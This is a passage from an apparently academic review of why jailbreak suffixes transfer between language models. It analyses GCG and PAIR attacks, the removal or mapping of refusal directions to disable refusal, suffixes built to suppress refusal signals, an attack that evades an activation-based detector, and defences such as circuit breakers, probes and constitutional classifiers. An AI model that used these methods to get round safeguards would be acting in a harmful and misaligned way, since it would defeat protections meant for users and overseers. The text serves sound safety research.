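It is also uncertain whether less overfitting caused the gain. Other parts of the attack changed along with the objective, and success on the source model, Llama 3, rose from 31.5% to 85.2%. If the new strings were less overfitted to Llama 3, they should have kept more of their success on the target models. But the average success rate on the targets was 58% of the source rate before the change and 59% after it, so by this measure the new strings were about as specific to Llama 3 as the old ones. The overfitting explanation fits the results better with Llama 2 7B as the source, where this ratio rose from 40% to 64%.

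### How the model perceives the request's intent

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) combine the ideas of lost focus and overfitting in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*. They argue that a suffix works by drawing the source model's focus away from the words that reveal harmful intent, and that it fails on the target model because this effect depends on the source model's parameters.

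To measure this focus, they had a model complete a sentence about the intent of the text. They removed one token of the text at a time and recorded how much the model's prediction changed. The larger the change, the higher the token's perceived importance. The table gives the shares for one harmful five-word request, in which two words reveal the intent. The source was Llama 2 7B Chat and the target was Llama 2 13B Chat.

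| Model and text | Two revealing words | Three other words | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, request alone | 41% | 59% | |
| Source, request alone | 58% | 42% | |
| Source, with suffix | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Source, with the suffix's halves swapped | 24% | 37% | 40% |
| Target, request alone | 58% | 42% | |
| Target, with suffix | 26% | 39% | 35% |

All five words are about equally important to the base model, while the revealing ones stand out in the two chat models. When the suffix is added, the source model complies and the target model refuses. Lin and colleagues conclude that the target refocused on the revealing words.

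Their figures support a slightly different conclusion. With the suffix added, the two revealing words receive an average of 13% of the attention each in the target, the same as the other three words. The suffix has therefore removed their prominence in the target as well, yet the target still refuses. The models differ in the share of attention left to the whole request, which is 37% in the source, where the attack succeeds, and 65% in the target, where it fails. This fits better with the idea that a strong suffix draws attention away from the entire request, but the figures cover only one request and one suffix.

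Swapping the two halves of the suffix lowered its share in the source from 63% to 40%, and the source went back to refusing. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the suffix relies on a fragile interaction between its tokens, which another model is unlikely to reproduce. The test shows that order matters within the source, but not that suffixes which depend on order transfer less well, although *Evil twins are not that evil* reports something similar for other machine-made prompts.

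They also compared the source and target models across all of AdvBench by summing the differences in each token's importance. The total was about 12,900 for GCG suffixes and 9,300 for PAIR, an attack that writes its prompts in ordinary language. Longer inputs have more differences to sum, but in the worked example PAIR added 130 tokens and GCG only 19, so length can't explain GCG's higher total. The totals suggest that models disagree more about gibberish than about ordinary prose, and they are better evidence for this than the single example.

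Overfitting to the source can't be the whole explanation, because suffixes from one source have very different success rates on different targets. GCG suffixes from Llama 2 7B succeeded on 1.4% of requests to Llama 2 13B and 1.7% to Llama 3.1 8B, but on 92.3% to Vicuna 13B and 96.1% to a Mistral model. Lin and colleagues counted these successes with a list of refusal phrases, which inflates the high rates. But the replies from Vicuna and the Mistral model also averaged about 3.2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.05 for the two Llama targets. Overfitting can account for this contrast only if some targets also resemble the source in the relevant way or are easier to jailbreak, and these are the same two factors used in the accounts it was meant to replace.

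It is also unclear whether suffixes hide a request's harmfulness or only prevent the refusal that would normally follow. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) found that effective jailbreaks of several kinds noticeably reduce how harmful a prompt appears in the model's activations. *HARC* (2026) found that this isn't necessary, because one well-known role-play prompt suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Prompts from PAIR did the reverse. *HARC*'s comparison didn't include suffixes, but the earlier finding that suffixes hardly change a direction for harmfulness counts against their working by hiding intent. A suffix could still draw attention away from the request in the heads that produce refusal, while other parts of the model still represent the harm.

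Lin and colleagues tested their account with an attack that rewords the request so that no word stands out, without adding a suffix. It transferred far better than GCG, even when the source was BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words. BERT has had no safety training, so the attack can't have exploited a way of refusing that BERT shares with the targets. On GPT-4, the attack's success rate was 97.7% when replies were checked only against the list of refusal phrases, and 63.6% when GPT-4 also had to judge the reply harmful. Part of this success may have little to do with the source model, since rewording can make a request less harmful and the attack could try several versions on the target.

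## Whether shared geometry causes transfer between models

Similar geometry might cause transfer, or the way developers trained the models might produce both. The suffix push doesn't show which is true. The cross-model regressions by Ball and colleagues describe how a suffix optimised on Llama 3.2 works in Qwen, but they don't explain why it has this effect in a model it wasn't optimised on.

### Three causal pictures

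Shared geometry may cause transfer. Training would give two models similar activation spaces, so a suffix that moves one model's activations away from refusal would do the same to the other's. If so, changing one model's geometry should change how well suffixes transfer between them, even when its ordinary replies stay the same.

Alternatively, shared training might cause both similar geometry and transfer, without the geometry causing the transfer. Two developers who train on similar text and refusal examples could produce models that represent prompts similarly and also share a weakness at the start of the reply. Geometry would then stop predicting transfer once training was controlled for. The table shows the share of suffixes that transfer, using invented figures for 100 pairs of models.

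| | Similar geometry | Different geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training | 40 pairs, 30% | 10 pairs, 30% |
| Different training | 10 pairs, 5% | 40 pairs, 5% |
| All pairs | 50 pairs, 25% | 50 pairs, 10% |

Transfer looks two and a half times as common between models with similar geometry, but geometry makes no difference when training is the same. The loose correlation that Angell and colleagues found could have arisen in the same way, because models from one family tend to have more similar representations.

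In the third picture, which concerns only the target, a suffix pushes the target's activations away from refusal, and the low value along the refusal direction makes the target comply. A transferred suffix should then fail if a researcher holds that value at its usual level, and jailbreaks mostly failed when Yu and colleagues reset it. Once the researcher has measured the push in the target, knowing how similar the target is to the source should not help predict whether the suffix works. This picture is compatible with the other two, which concern why the same string produces a push in both models. Evidence that the push matters is therefore not evidence that shared geometry causes transfer.

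### When two directions count as the same

Copying a direction from one model into another proves little, because the rotation argument of Gupta and colleagues implies that this usually fails even between models that compute the same function. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. A refusal direction from such a model had no effect when the researchers copied it into another model. They concluded that the direction was specific to this kind of model, but the copy would probably have failed even if it were not.

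To compare directions properly, a researcher runs both models on the same prompts and fits a map M from the source's activations to the target's. The usual method minimises

Σ ‖M a_s(x) − a_t(x)‖²

over the prompts x, where a_s and a_t are the two models' activations. If v_s is the source's refusal direction, M v_s is its counterpart in the target. Removing M v_s from the target should then weaken refusal about as much as removing the target's own direction v_t.

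This test is almost guaranteed to succeed if the prompts include both harmful and harmless requests. Write h for a model's average activation on harmful requests and b for its average on harmless ones, so that v = h − b. A linear map that fits both kinds of prompt well sends h_s close to h_t and b_s close to b_t. Therefore

M v_s = M h_s − M b_s ≈ h_t − b_t = v_t.

The map has learned the target's refusal direction from the prompts, whether or not the two spaces have much else in common.

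### Moving a refusal direction between models

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* moved refusal directions between ordinary chat models and Mamba models, which carry information from token to token in a running state instead of using attention. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the target model answered unsafely.

| Source and target | Nothing removed | Target's own direction removed | Mapped direction removed | Random direction removed |
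|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 9.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba to Llama 3.1 | 2.5 | 50.5 | 79.0 | 8.0 |
| Mistral to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 9.5 |
| Falcon-Mamba to Mistral | 26.5 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 to Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0 | 42.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 |
| Falcon3-Mamba to Llama 3.1 | 2.5 | 51.5 | 55.5 | 2.5 |

The mapped directions clearly control refusal. However, the researchers fitted the map on harmful and harmless prompts together, and they acknowledge that a flexible map could construct the target's own direction. The random directions are a weak control because the researchers first removed any component along the target's refusal direction. In Llama 3.1, the direction mapped from Falcon-Mamba worked much better than Llama's own direction (79.0% against 50.5%), so the two can't be identical.

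The researchers therefore repeated the test with a map that can only rotate the space. From Llama 3.1 to Falcon-Mamba, the rotated direction raised the share of unsafe answers to 44.0%. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so it fits well only if the two sets of activations have much the same shape. But a rotation can turn any one direction into any other, and in 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million adjustable angles, so success with one direction does not prove that the spaces match.

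A detector of harmful prompts, trained on one model and rotated into another, provides better evidence. When the hardest category of prompts was held out entirely, the rotated detector scored 0.75 and the target model's own detector scored 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. That category is apparently hard to detect in both models. The correspondence was weaker in RWKV-6, a model with another kind of running state. Removing the mapped direction raised its unsafe answers from 3.0% to 54.7%, but removing a random direction also raised them, to 32.3%.

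### Maps that never see a harmful request

A fairer test fits the map on text unrelated to refusal. *PRISM* (2026) does this when moving directions between two Ministral models. Steering vectors are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) found in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that a linear map with a constant shift can carry these vectors from small models to large ones.

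In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) used about 1,000 general conversations to fit activation maps in both directions between seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The maps also carried a steering intervention from one model to another. The maps worked best when they built each target layer from several neighbouring source layers, so comparing refusal directions at one layer in each model may miss part of the correspondence.

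*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) reports the highest success rates without using any harmful prompts on the target. Cristofano computed directions for 20 concepts in each model and expressed the source's refusal direction as a weighted sum of the source's concept directions. He then applied the same weights to the target's concept directions and suppressed the resulting direction. Refusals fell from 98% to 2% in Ministral-3-14B with weights from Qwen3-VL-2B, from 95% to 14% in Ministral-3-3B with weights from Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 99% to 5% in Qwen3-VL-8B with weights from Ministral-3-3B.

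This result is weaker because the concepts included safety flagging and deception, both prominent in the refusal directions. If safety flagging lies close to refusal in every model, a large weight on that one concept would find the target's refusal direction even if the models shared little other geometry. Repeating the experiment without the safety-related concepts would test this.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared the vectors for individual tokens across models. They took the same 20,000 tokens in two models, computed the cosine between every pair of tokens in each, and correlated the results. The correlations were mostly high within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but low within Gemma 2. They also fitted a map using only token vectors and used it to transfer steering vectors for seven behaviours from smaller Llama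 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter one, usually with similar effects. Refusal was one of the seven, but they measured it with two-choice questions, such as whether there is a God, rather than with harmful requests.

They also compared the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate token vectors for input and output, with other models in the family. The output vectors correlated strongly with those of the other models, but the input vectors didn't. A suffix enters a model through the input vectors, so correlated output vectors are weak evidence that the suffix will have the same effect in two models.

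All of these maps rely on prompts, concepts or tokens that the researchers matched between models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did without matched data. They studied text encoders, which turn a passage into a single vector, and trained a translator between two encoders using different passages for each. For most pairs of encoders, the translated vector of a new passage was closest, out of 8,192 candidates, to the second encoder's own vector for that passage more than 90% of the time. Since the translator had no matched passages to learn from, the shapes of the two spaces must have a lot in common.

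The researchers trained the translation on questions and encyclopedia passages, and it worked much less well on unfamiliar text. With one pair of encoders, it matched medical records to the right counterpart only 1% of the time, although the average cosine similarity with the right answer was still 0.82. Cosine similarity can therefore be high even when the translation fails to match individual texts. A gibberish suffix is much further from ordinary prose than a medical record is.

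### From a shared direction to a shared suffix

Matching directions are not enough for transfer, because the same suffix must also move both models' activations along them. We could test whether it does by fitting M on harmless prompts and then measuring the shift d_s that a suffix causes in the source. The predicted push in the target is

−(M d_s) · v_t,

where the minus sign appears because a push is a movement against the refusal direction. Comparing this with the actual push would show whether the correspondence extends to suffixes.

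Suppose M maps a suffix's shift in the source to (−3, 1), and the target's refusal direction is (2, 0). The predicted push is 6. If the suffix actually shifts the target's activation by (−0.5, 4), the true push is only 1. The map would overestimate the push for this string, however well it fits ordinary prompts.

### One direction in many languages

Refusal directions also carry over between languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts into 14 languages and found a direction computed from English prompts could bypass refusal in the other languages almost perfectly. Directions from other safety-aligned languages worked too. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measures how much of the English direction reappears when the prompts are in languages with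 less training data.

This universality is across languages within one model. The English and translated prompts pass through the same weights and produce activations in the same coordinates, so the researchers don't need to map one activation space onto another. The finding makes it more plausible that a refusal direction represents something more general than the wording of a request, but it can't show that a second model has the same direction or responds to a suffix in the same way.

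### More than one refusal direction

Comparing models is harder if each has several refusal directions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They adjusted a vector until removing it made the model answer harmful requests but barely changed its replies to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

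In every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, they found sets of such directions with up to five dimensions. Each set is a cone, which consists of all the vectors

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where the vectors b are perpendicular to one another and no λ is negative. In the larger cones, some directions controlled refusal much less well than others.

Two perpendicular directions were not independent, because removing one also weakened the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions whose removal left the others' strength unchanged at every layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose with each additional direction removed, and removing four or more together worked better than removing the usual refusal direction. However, they optimised all the directions towards the same sample answers, which they had produced by removing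 the usual direction, so the search may have missed other ways of refusing.

They also used GCG to make suffixes that suppress one of the independent directions. These suffixes substantially lowered the model's activation along that direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. Suffix push, as Ball and colleagues define it, doesn't measure movement along that direction, so it may miss part of a suffix's effect. In an invented example, a model refuses if either of two independent signals is above 4.

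| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, request alone | 10 | 3 | Refuses |
| Source, with suffix | 2 | 3 | Complies |
| Target, request alone | 10 | 8 | Refuses |
| Target, with suffix | 2 | 8 | Refuses |

The suffix lowers the first signal by 8 in both models but doesn't transfer, because a second signal still makes the target refuse. Measuring only the first signal would show perfect agreement between the models despite the failed transfer.

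Different directions can also have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 kinds of refusal and found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between their directions, but steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, perhaps because the directions share a common core. A cosine of 0.5 between a mapped direction and the target model's own direction therefore doesn't prove that the two models refuse in different ways.

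The usual refusal direction may also mix refusal with the recognition of harm, because the requests used to compute it differ in both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that steering along a harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm. *HARC* found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and that the general structure recurs in five model families.

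A successful map between models might therefore reflect only a shared concept of harm. To separate refusal from harm, researchers could compute the refusal direction from equally harmful requests, some of which the model refuses and some of which it answers. They could then check whether this direction also maps between models.

### Same training, different weaknesses

If shared training explains why models have the same weaknesses, two models with the same data and safety training should fall to nearly the same jailbreaks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 models with one billion parameters each. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they used three base models whose training differed only in the random seed. They then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same examples in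 a different order.

They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on every model, sampled 20 replies to each, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. The table gives the average correlation of these rates between two models, corrected for sampling noise.

| What the two models share, apart from safety training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different base models | 0.811 |
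| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the base model lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The 0.173 drop stayed almost the same when the safety data was replaced with other public safety data. So shared training data does not explain most of the agreement between two copies of a base model. The data mattered more for how often a model failed, accounting for about half of the variation in failure rate.

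Even models that share neither base model nor data agree quite closely, perhaps because some jailbreaks are strong against all models. On 1,212 prompts that combine a set of templates with a set of requests, Chang and colleagues subtracted the general strength of each template and the difficulty of each request. This widened the gap between the first two rows of the table from 0.210 to 0.525 on these prompts. Much of the agreement between separately trained models therefore comes from strong templates and easy requests, just as transfer often comes from strong suffixes and weak targets.

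These results count against a simple version of the second causal picture, in which the training recipe determines which jailbreaks work. They don't establish the first, because two copies of one base model have similar geometry but also share their starting weights and probably behave alike.

The jailbreaks were also fixed prompts, not optimised suffixes. Choosing the best of 91 templates on one model is a mild form of optimisation. The chosen template was also the best for another copy of the same base model in 67% of cases, but for a base model with a different seed in only 27%. GCG chooses among far more strings, so its suffixes may depend even more on one particular training run. However, a template that isn't the best on a second model can still work there. The top 10% of prompts on one model worked about 93% as often on a model trained on the same data with a different seed.

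### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would change a model's geometry while keeping its ordinary behaviour fixed, and then change its ordinary behaviour while keeping its geometry fixed. Ordinary behaviour here means the model's replies to harmless requests and to harmful requests without a suffix. Replies to requests with a suffix have to be free to vary, because two models that respond identically to all suffixes are vulnerable to exactly the same ones. The experiment would then test whether geometry affects how a model extends its ordinary behaviour to strings unlike any in its training.

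To test whether shared geometry causes transfer, a researcher has to change a property that rotation preserves, such as which prompts have activations close together. Only rotating the activations is not enough, because it can leave every output the same.

For the first half, the researcher would make three copies of a source model and train each to keep giving the original's ordinary replies. The researcher would also train the first copy to match the target's geometry on harmless prompts, the second to match an unrelated model's, and the third to differ more from the target's. The researcher would then run GCG on each copy with the same requests and number of steps, and compare how often equally strong suffixes from the three copies work on the unchanged target.

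If geometry causes transfer, suffixes from the first copy should transfer best and those from the third worst. The second copy shows whether any extra training has the same effect. If geometry is only a by-product of shared training, all three sets should transfer about equally well.

In the reverse experiment, a researcher would freeze two copies of the source model up to the layer where similarity is measured and train only the later layers, one copy on the target's harmless replies and the other on an unrelated model's. The similarity score would stay the same because training wouldn't change the measured layer or any before it. If only the first copy's suffixes transferred better, similar behaviour would matter even without more similar geometry at that layer. Geometry in the later layers would still change, so the researcher should repeat the test with the freeze at different depths.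 The distillation experiment by Angell and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of behaviour and geometry because it changed both.

To test the third picture, the researcher would run the transferred suffixes on the target while holding its value along the refusal direction at the usual level, then repeat the test with a different direction as a control. If the copy with the target's geometry produced better suffixes, and this advantage disappeared only when the refusal direction was held fixed, that would be good evidence that shared geometry causes transfer through the push.

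Each copy would need many separate searches, because luck affects the result so much. With the standard deviation of 17.9 points that Yang and colleagues found on GPT-3.5, and n searches per copy, the standard error of the difference between two copies is

17.9 × √(2/n).

Each model needs about 26 searches for a 10-point difference to be twice its standard error. Three would be far too few, though the spread could be smaller on other targets.

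An easier first step would be to use the models that Chang and colleagues have released. Their main set contains 75 pairs that share a base model and 300 that share only pretraining data, all with the same architecture and safety training. Researchers could make suffixes on these models and test whether geometry predicts transfer among the 300 pairs, where differences in data or safety training can't explain the results. They would have to measure each model's geometry directly, because a shared seed doesn't guarantee shared geometry. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original seed on their own hardware, the new models' jailbreak results matched the original's barely more closely than those of models from different seeds did.

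## What each account predicts for safeguards

A safeguard can stop suffixes made for other models without stopping suffixes made for the model it protects. In the tests by Meade and colleagues, for example, Gemma 2B resisted suffixes from the best source models but not those made for Gemma 2B itself. Resistance to transfer matters most when a developer keeps a model's weights secret, because outsiders then can't run GCG on it. The accounts of transfer make predictions only about resistance to transfer, so robustness to a direct attack needs a separate test.

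### Making gradients differ

If transfer depends on aligned gradients, developers should be able to reduce it by training models whose gradients point in different directions. Researchers have tried this with ensembles of image classifiers, which combine several networks' outputs into one answer. To fool the ensemble, an attacker has to fool enough of its members at once, which should be hard if an image that fools one member doesn't fool the others.

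*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) added a training penalty for aligned gradients among an ensemble's members. The input changes that fooled different members then overlapped less, and the ensemble resisted attacks better. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) rated ensembles by how much their members' gradients disagreed and found that this rating correlated with robustness. *Guardian of the Ensembles* (2021) applied the same idea to the gradients of each layer. These results, along with the pairs of digit classifiers that Adam and colleagues trained to have perpendicular gradients, are reasonable support for the prediction in images.

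But low transfer between the members doesn't make the ensemble robust to a direct attack. Suppose it has M members whose gradients are perpendicular and all of length G. To first order, a step of length e along one member's gradient raises that member's loss by eG and leaves the others unchanged, so nothing transfers. An attacker with access to the whole ensemble would step along the sum of the gradients instead. The sum has length G√M, and its dot product with each member's gradient is G², so the step raises every member's loss by

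e × G² / (G√M) = eG / √M.

When four ensemble members have perpendicular gradients, a step that attacks all four raises each member's loss half as much as a step of the same length aimed at that member alone. Training for perpendicular gradients has eliminated transfer between the members, but a direct attack can still do the same damage to all four by doubling the change to the image.

Perpendicular gradients also limit attacks from models outside the ensemble, but only loosely. The squared cosines between an outside gradient and the members' gradients can't add up to more than 1, so the outside gradient can't have a cosine above 1/√M with all M members at once. For four members, the limit is 0.5. Chen and colleagues measured an average cosine of only 0.024 between large image networks, and attacks still transferred. Lowering the limit to 0.024 would take more than 1,700 members. Gradient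 diversity should therefore help most with small networks, whose gradients start out well aligned.

Long steps cause another problem. If the gradient of the target's loss changes by at most β per unit of distance, a step of length e raises the loss by at most

e × ‖g_t‖ × cos θ + βe² / 2.

Perpendicular gradients remove only the first term. For a step of length 2, the second term is 0.2 when β is 0.1 and 2 when β is 1. If a rise of 1 is enough to change the answer, the attack can still succeed on the more sharply curved model. This is a reason to train for smoothness as well as gradient diversity, as *TRS* (2021) does.

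A developer could train a chat model so that its token gradients differ from those of a popular open model with the same tokenizer. If the gradient account is right, suffixes from the open model should work less often on the new model, while suffixes made on the new model itself might work as well as they would have without this training. No one appears to have tried this defence on chat models. Curvature could matter even more in these models, because every token swap moves the input a long way in embedding space.

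### Moving or spreading refusal

The refusal direction account predicts that a model will resist transferred suffixes better if a push along one direction is no longer enough to stop it refusing. One way to achieve this is to act on the harmful content itself. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble those of the original model, which disrupts a harmful answer even after the model has begun to write it. In simplified form, the training loss is

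max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + ‖h − h₀‖ on harmless text,

where h₀ is the original model's activation and h is the new one. The first term reroutes harmful representations, and the second keeps ordinary ones in place to protect the model's usefulness. The study reports little loss of ordinary ability.

It also compared rerouting with harmfulness probes, which read the activations to detect harm but don't change them. The table gives GCG's success rate in per cent.

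| | No added defence | Two harmfulness probes | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.7 | 18.0 and 14.6 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.5 | 11.6 and 9.1 | 2.5 |

These rates are for attacks made directly on the defended models, so they measure direct robustness. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) comes closer to testing transfer, because its suffixes came from a trained generator instead of a new search on the defended model. Against a Llama 2 model with circuit breakers, the suffixes succeeded on 0 of 100 requests in one set and 10 of 520 in another.

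Circuit breakers evidently work against suffixes, but their success is only weak evidence for the refusal direction account. They are meant to disrupt a harmful answer whether or not the model would have refused, so they could also stop a suffix that works by capturing attention or exploiting a weak opening. The probe results suggest that probes can still detect harm in a model's activations when a suffix has prevented a refusal. That fits the earlier finding that suffixes hardly change a harmfulness direction, although the probes might be detecting the harmful reply rather than the request.

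Latent adversarial training tests the account more directly. It disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches the model to behave safely anyway. Yu and colleagues used a version that removes the refusal direction, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. This made their models more robust to several kinds of attack. To test whether the training reduces transfer, researchers would have to try the same suffixes, developed on other models, before and after it.

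Spreading refusal over several directions should reduce transfer more than it reduces the success of direct attacks. Suppose a target refuses if any of three independent signals stays high, and a suffix from another model has a 40% chance of suppressing each one. The suffix would suppress all three only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). A search on the target itself can succeed more often because it can keep changing the suffix until all three are low. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions in one model, but they did not test whether models with more of them are better protected.

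Attacks that adapt to a defence can undo much of its apparent protection. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for ordinary GCG against a detector that uses activations, but up to 53.4% for an attack designed to get past that detector.

The same study built a replacement detector that compares a prompt's activations with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, giving 15 numbers per prompt. It flags prompts whose numbers lie unusually far from the normal pattern, and it needs no jailbreak examples to set that pattern. It separated the attack that had beaten the older detector from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.99, and it detected five of nine standard kinds of attack perfectly. A jailbreak can therefore leave a recognisable trace along the refusal direction even when it stops the model from refusing. Such a detector could catch a suffix whether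 or not the source and target models share a refusal direction.

### Putting the safeguard outside the model

If overall similarity between models explains transfer, developers who build on an open model or train on another model's replies take on some of that model's weaknesses. The evidence that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their parents supports this. Tan and colleagues used their findings about a parent model's activations to build a defence for models fine-tuned from it, and report that the defence reduces transfer from the parent without making the fine-tuned models worse at their tasks.

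Angell and colleagues argue that stronger refusal training can't solve the problem, because imitating a model's harmless replies is enough to produce suffixes that transfer to it more often. They recommend classifiers outside the model, which developers can audit and update without retraining it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses such classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They had a language model generate examples of each, then trained two classifiers on these examples. The input classifier reads the prompt, and the output classifier scores the reply as the model writes it and stops the reply if the score passes a threshold.

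The researchers tested an improved version on requests related to chemical weapons. Jailbreaks of types held out from training succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The success rates cover many kinds of jailbreak, with no separate rate for suffixes.

The researchers also compared several versions of the system on prompts that people had written to attack an earlier prototype. This comparison bears on whether classifiers help more than refusal training.

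| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Model with safety training | About 14% |
| With an input classifier added | 2% |
| With input and output classifiers added | 0.5% |

Safety training made little difference, while the classifiers stopped nearly everything. But many of the attackers changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards, which is probably why even the model without safety training gave few useful answers. The test also didn't compare the classifiers with an equal effort put into more refusal training.

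The classifiers' success doesn't specifically support the similarity account either. An output classifier that reads only the reply never receives the suffix, so the suffix can't affect it directly, however similar the two models are. Sharma and colleagues expect this classifier to be effective against GCG. The input classifier does receive the suffix, but an ordinary GCG search optimizes the suffix to make the model begin its reply agreeably, not to lower the classifier's harmfulness score.

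The similarity account gives a reason to worry about the prototype's classifiers, because Anthropic trained them from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. If related models share flaws in how they represent text, an input classifier built from an unrelated model should be safer. Comparing the two kinds of classifier on the same transferred suffixes would be a good test of the account.

About 183 active participants also tested the prototype's direct robustness, spending an estimated 4,720 hours trying to find one strategy that would make it answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable as a product. The most successful participants mainly exploited the grading, for instance by submitting very long answers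 that happened to contain many of the expected terms. Such problems are one reason to check how a judge performs on different kinds of attack, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* recommends.

### The cost and robustness of newer classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the prompt, because attackers had found ways to disguise replies so that they looked harmless on their own. This change may be a drawback against suffixes, since the classifier now reads the suffix while it judges the reply.

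They then reduced the computation in two steps. First, they had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Then, in the final system, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the system combines their scores.

The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got a model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The amount of computation is relative to the older system's.

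| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The new system clearly uses much less compute than the older one. Its false refusal rate improved less than it may seem, because Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, while their own version of the older system had a rate of only 0.073%.

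The gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were no better than the older one, 198,000 attempts would uncover about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding at most one would be e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7), or about 12%. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. With substantial effort and automated tools, experts outside the reward programme found attacks on the third system that worked across the questions. All these tests measure direct robustness, since people attacked each system itself.

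The final system is only partly external to the model. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, a probe that used activations from every layer missed about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with that classifier worked better than combining two external classifiers, because the probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's. This complicates the case for moving safeguards out of the model, since its activations can help detect an attack even if its refusals are unreliable.

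### Changing geometry without changing behaviour

On the shared behaviour account, changing a model's internal geometry shouldn't stop transferred suffixes unless it also changes the model's replies to them. The clearest case is the rotation described by Gupta and colleagues, which changes a model's activations but leaves every suffix working as before.

Circuit breakers don't contradict this, because they change both the model's geometry and its replies. A probe that blocks a reply leaves the model's geometry and what it would have written unchanged, but changes how the whole system responds. So we can't tell from the success of these defences whether shared behaviour or shared geometry explains transfer.

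The account also suggests a different defence, in which a developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests followed by many kinds of random string while still answering harmless requests followed by the same strings. This might reduce transfer from known sources but leave the model open to a direct search, which can find strings unlike any in the training data.

### What system cards report in 2026

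Developers publish system cards to describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two kinds of jailbreak test on the model without the classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products.

One test of Astra uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Astra refused at high rates. This tests transfer between models from the same developer, but OpenAI doesn't describe the prompts as optimised suffixes.

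The comparison with the older models exaggerates Astra's advantage. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each fails on its own random 10% of prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts that beat the older model, the older model will refuse none of them and the newer one will refuse about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models' lower scores are expected for this reason.

The other test measures direct robustness. Attackers talk with the model and adapt to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, and OpenAI notes that these attackers differed considerably from those it used in training.

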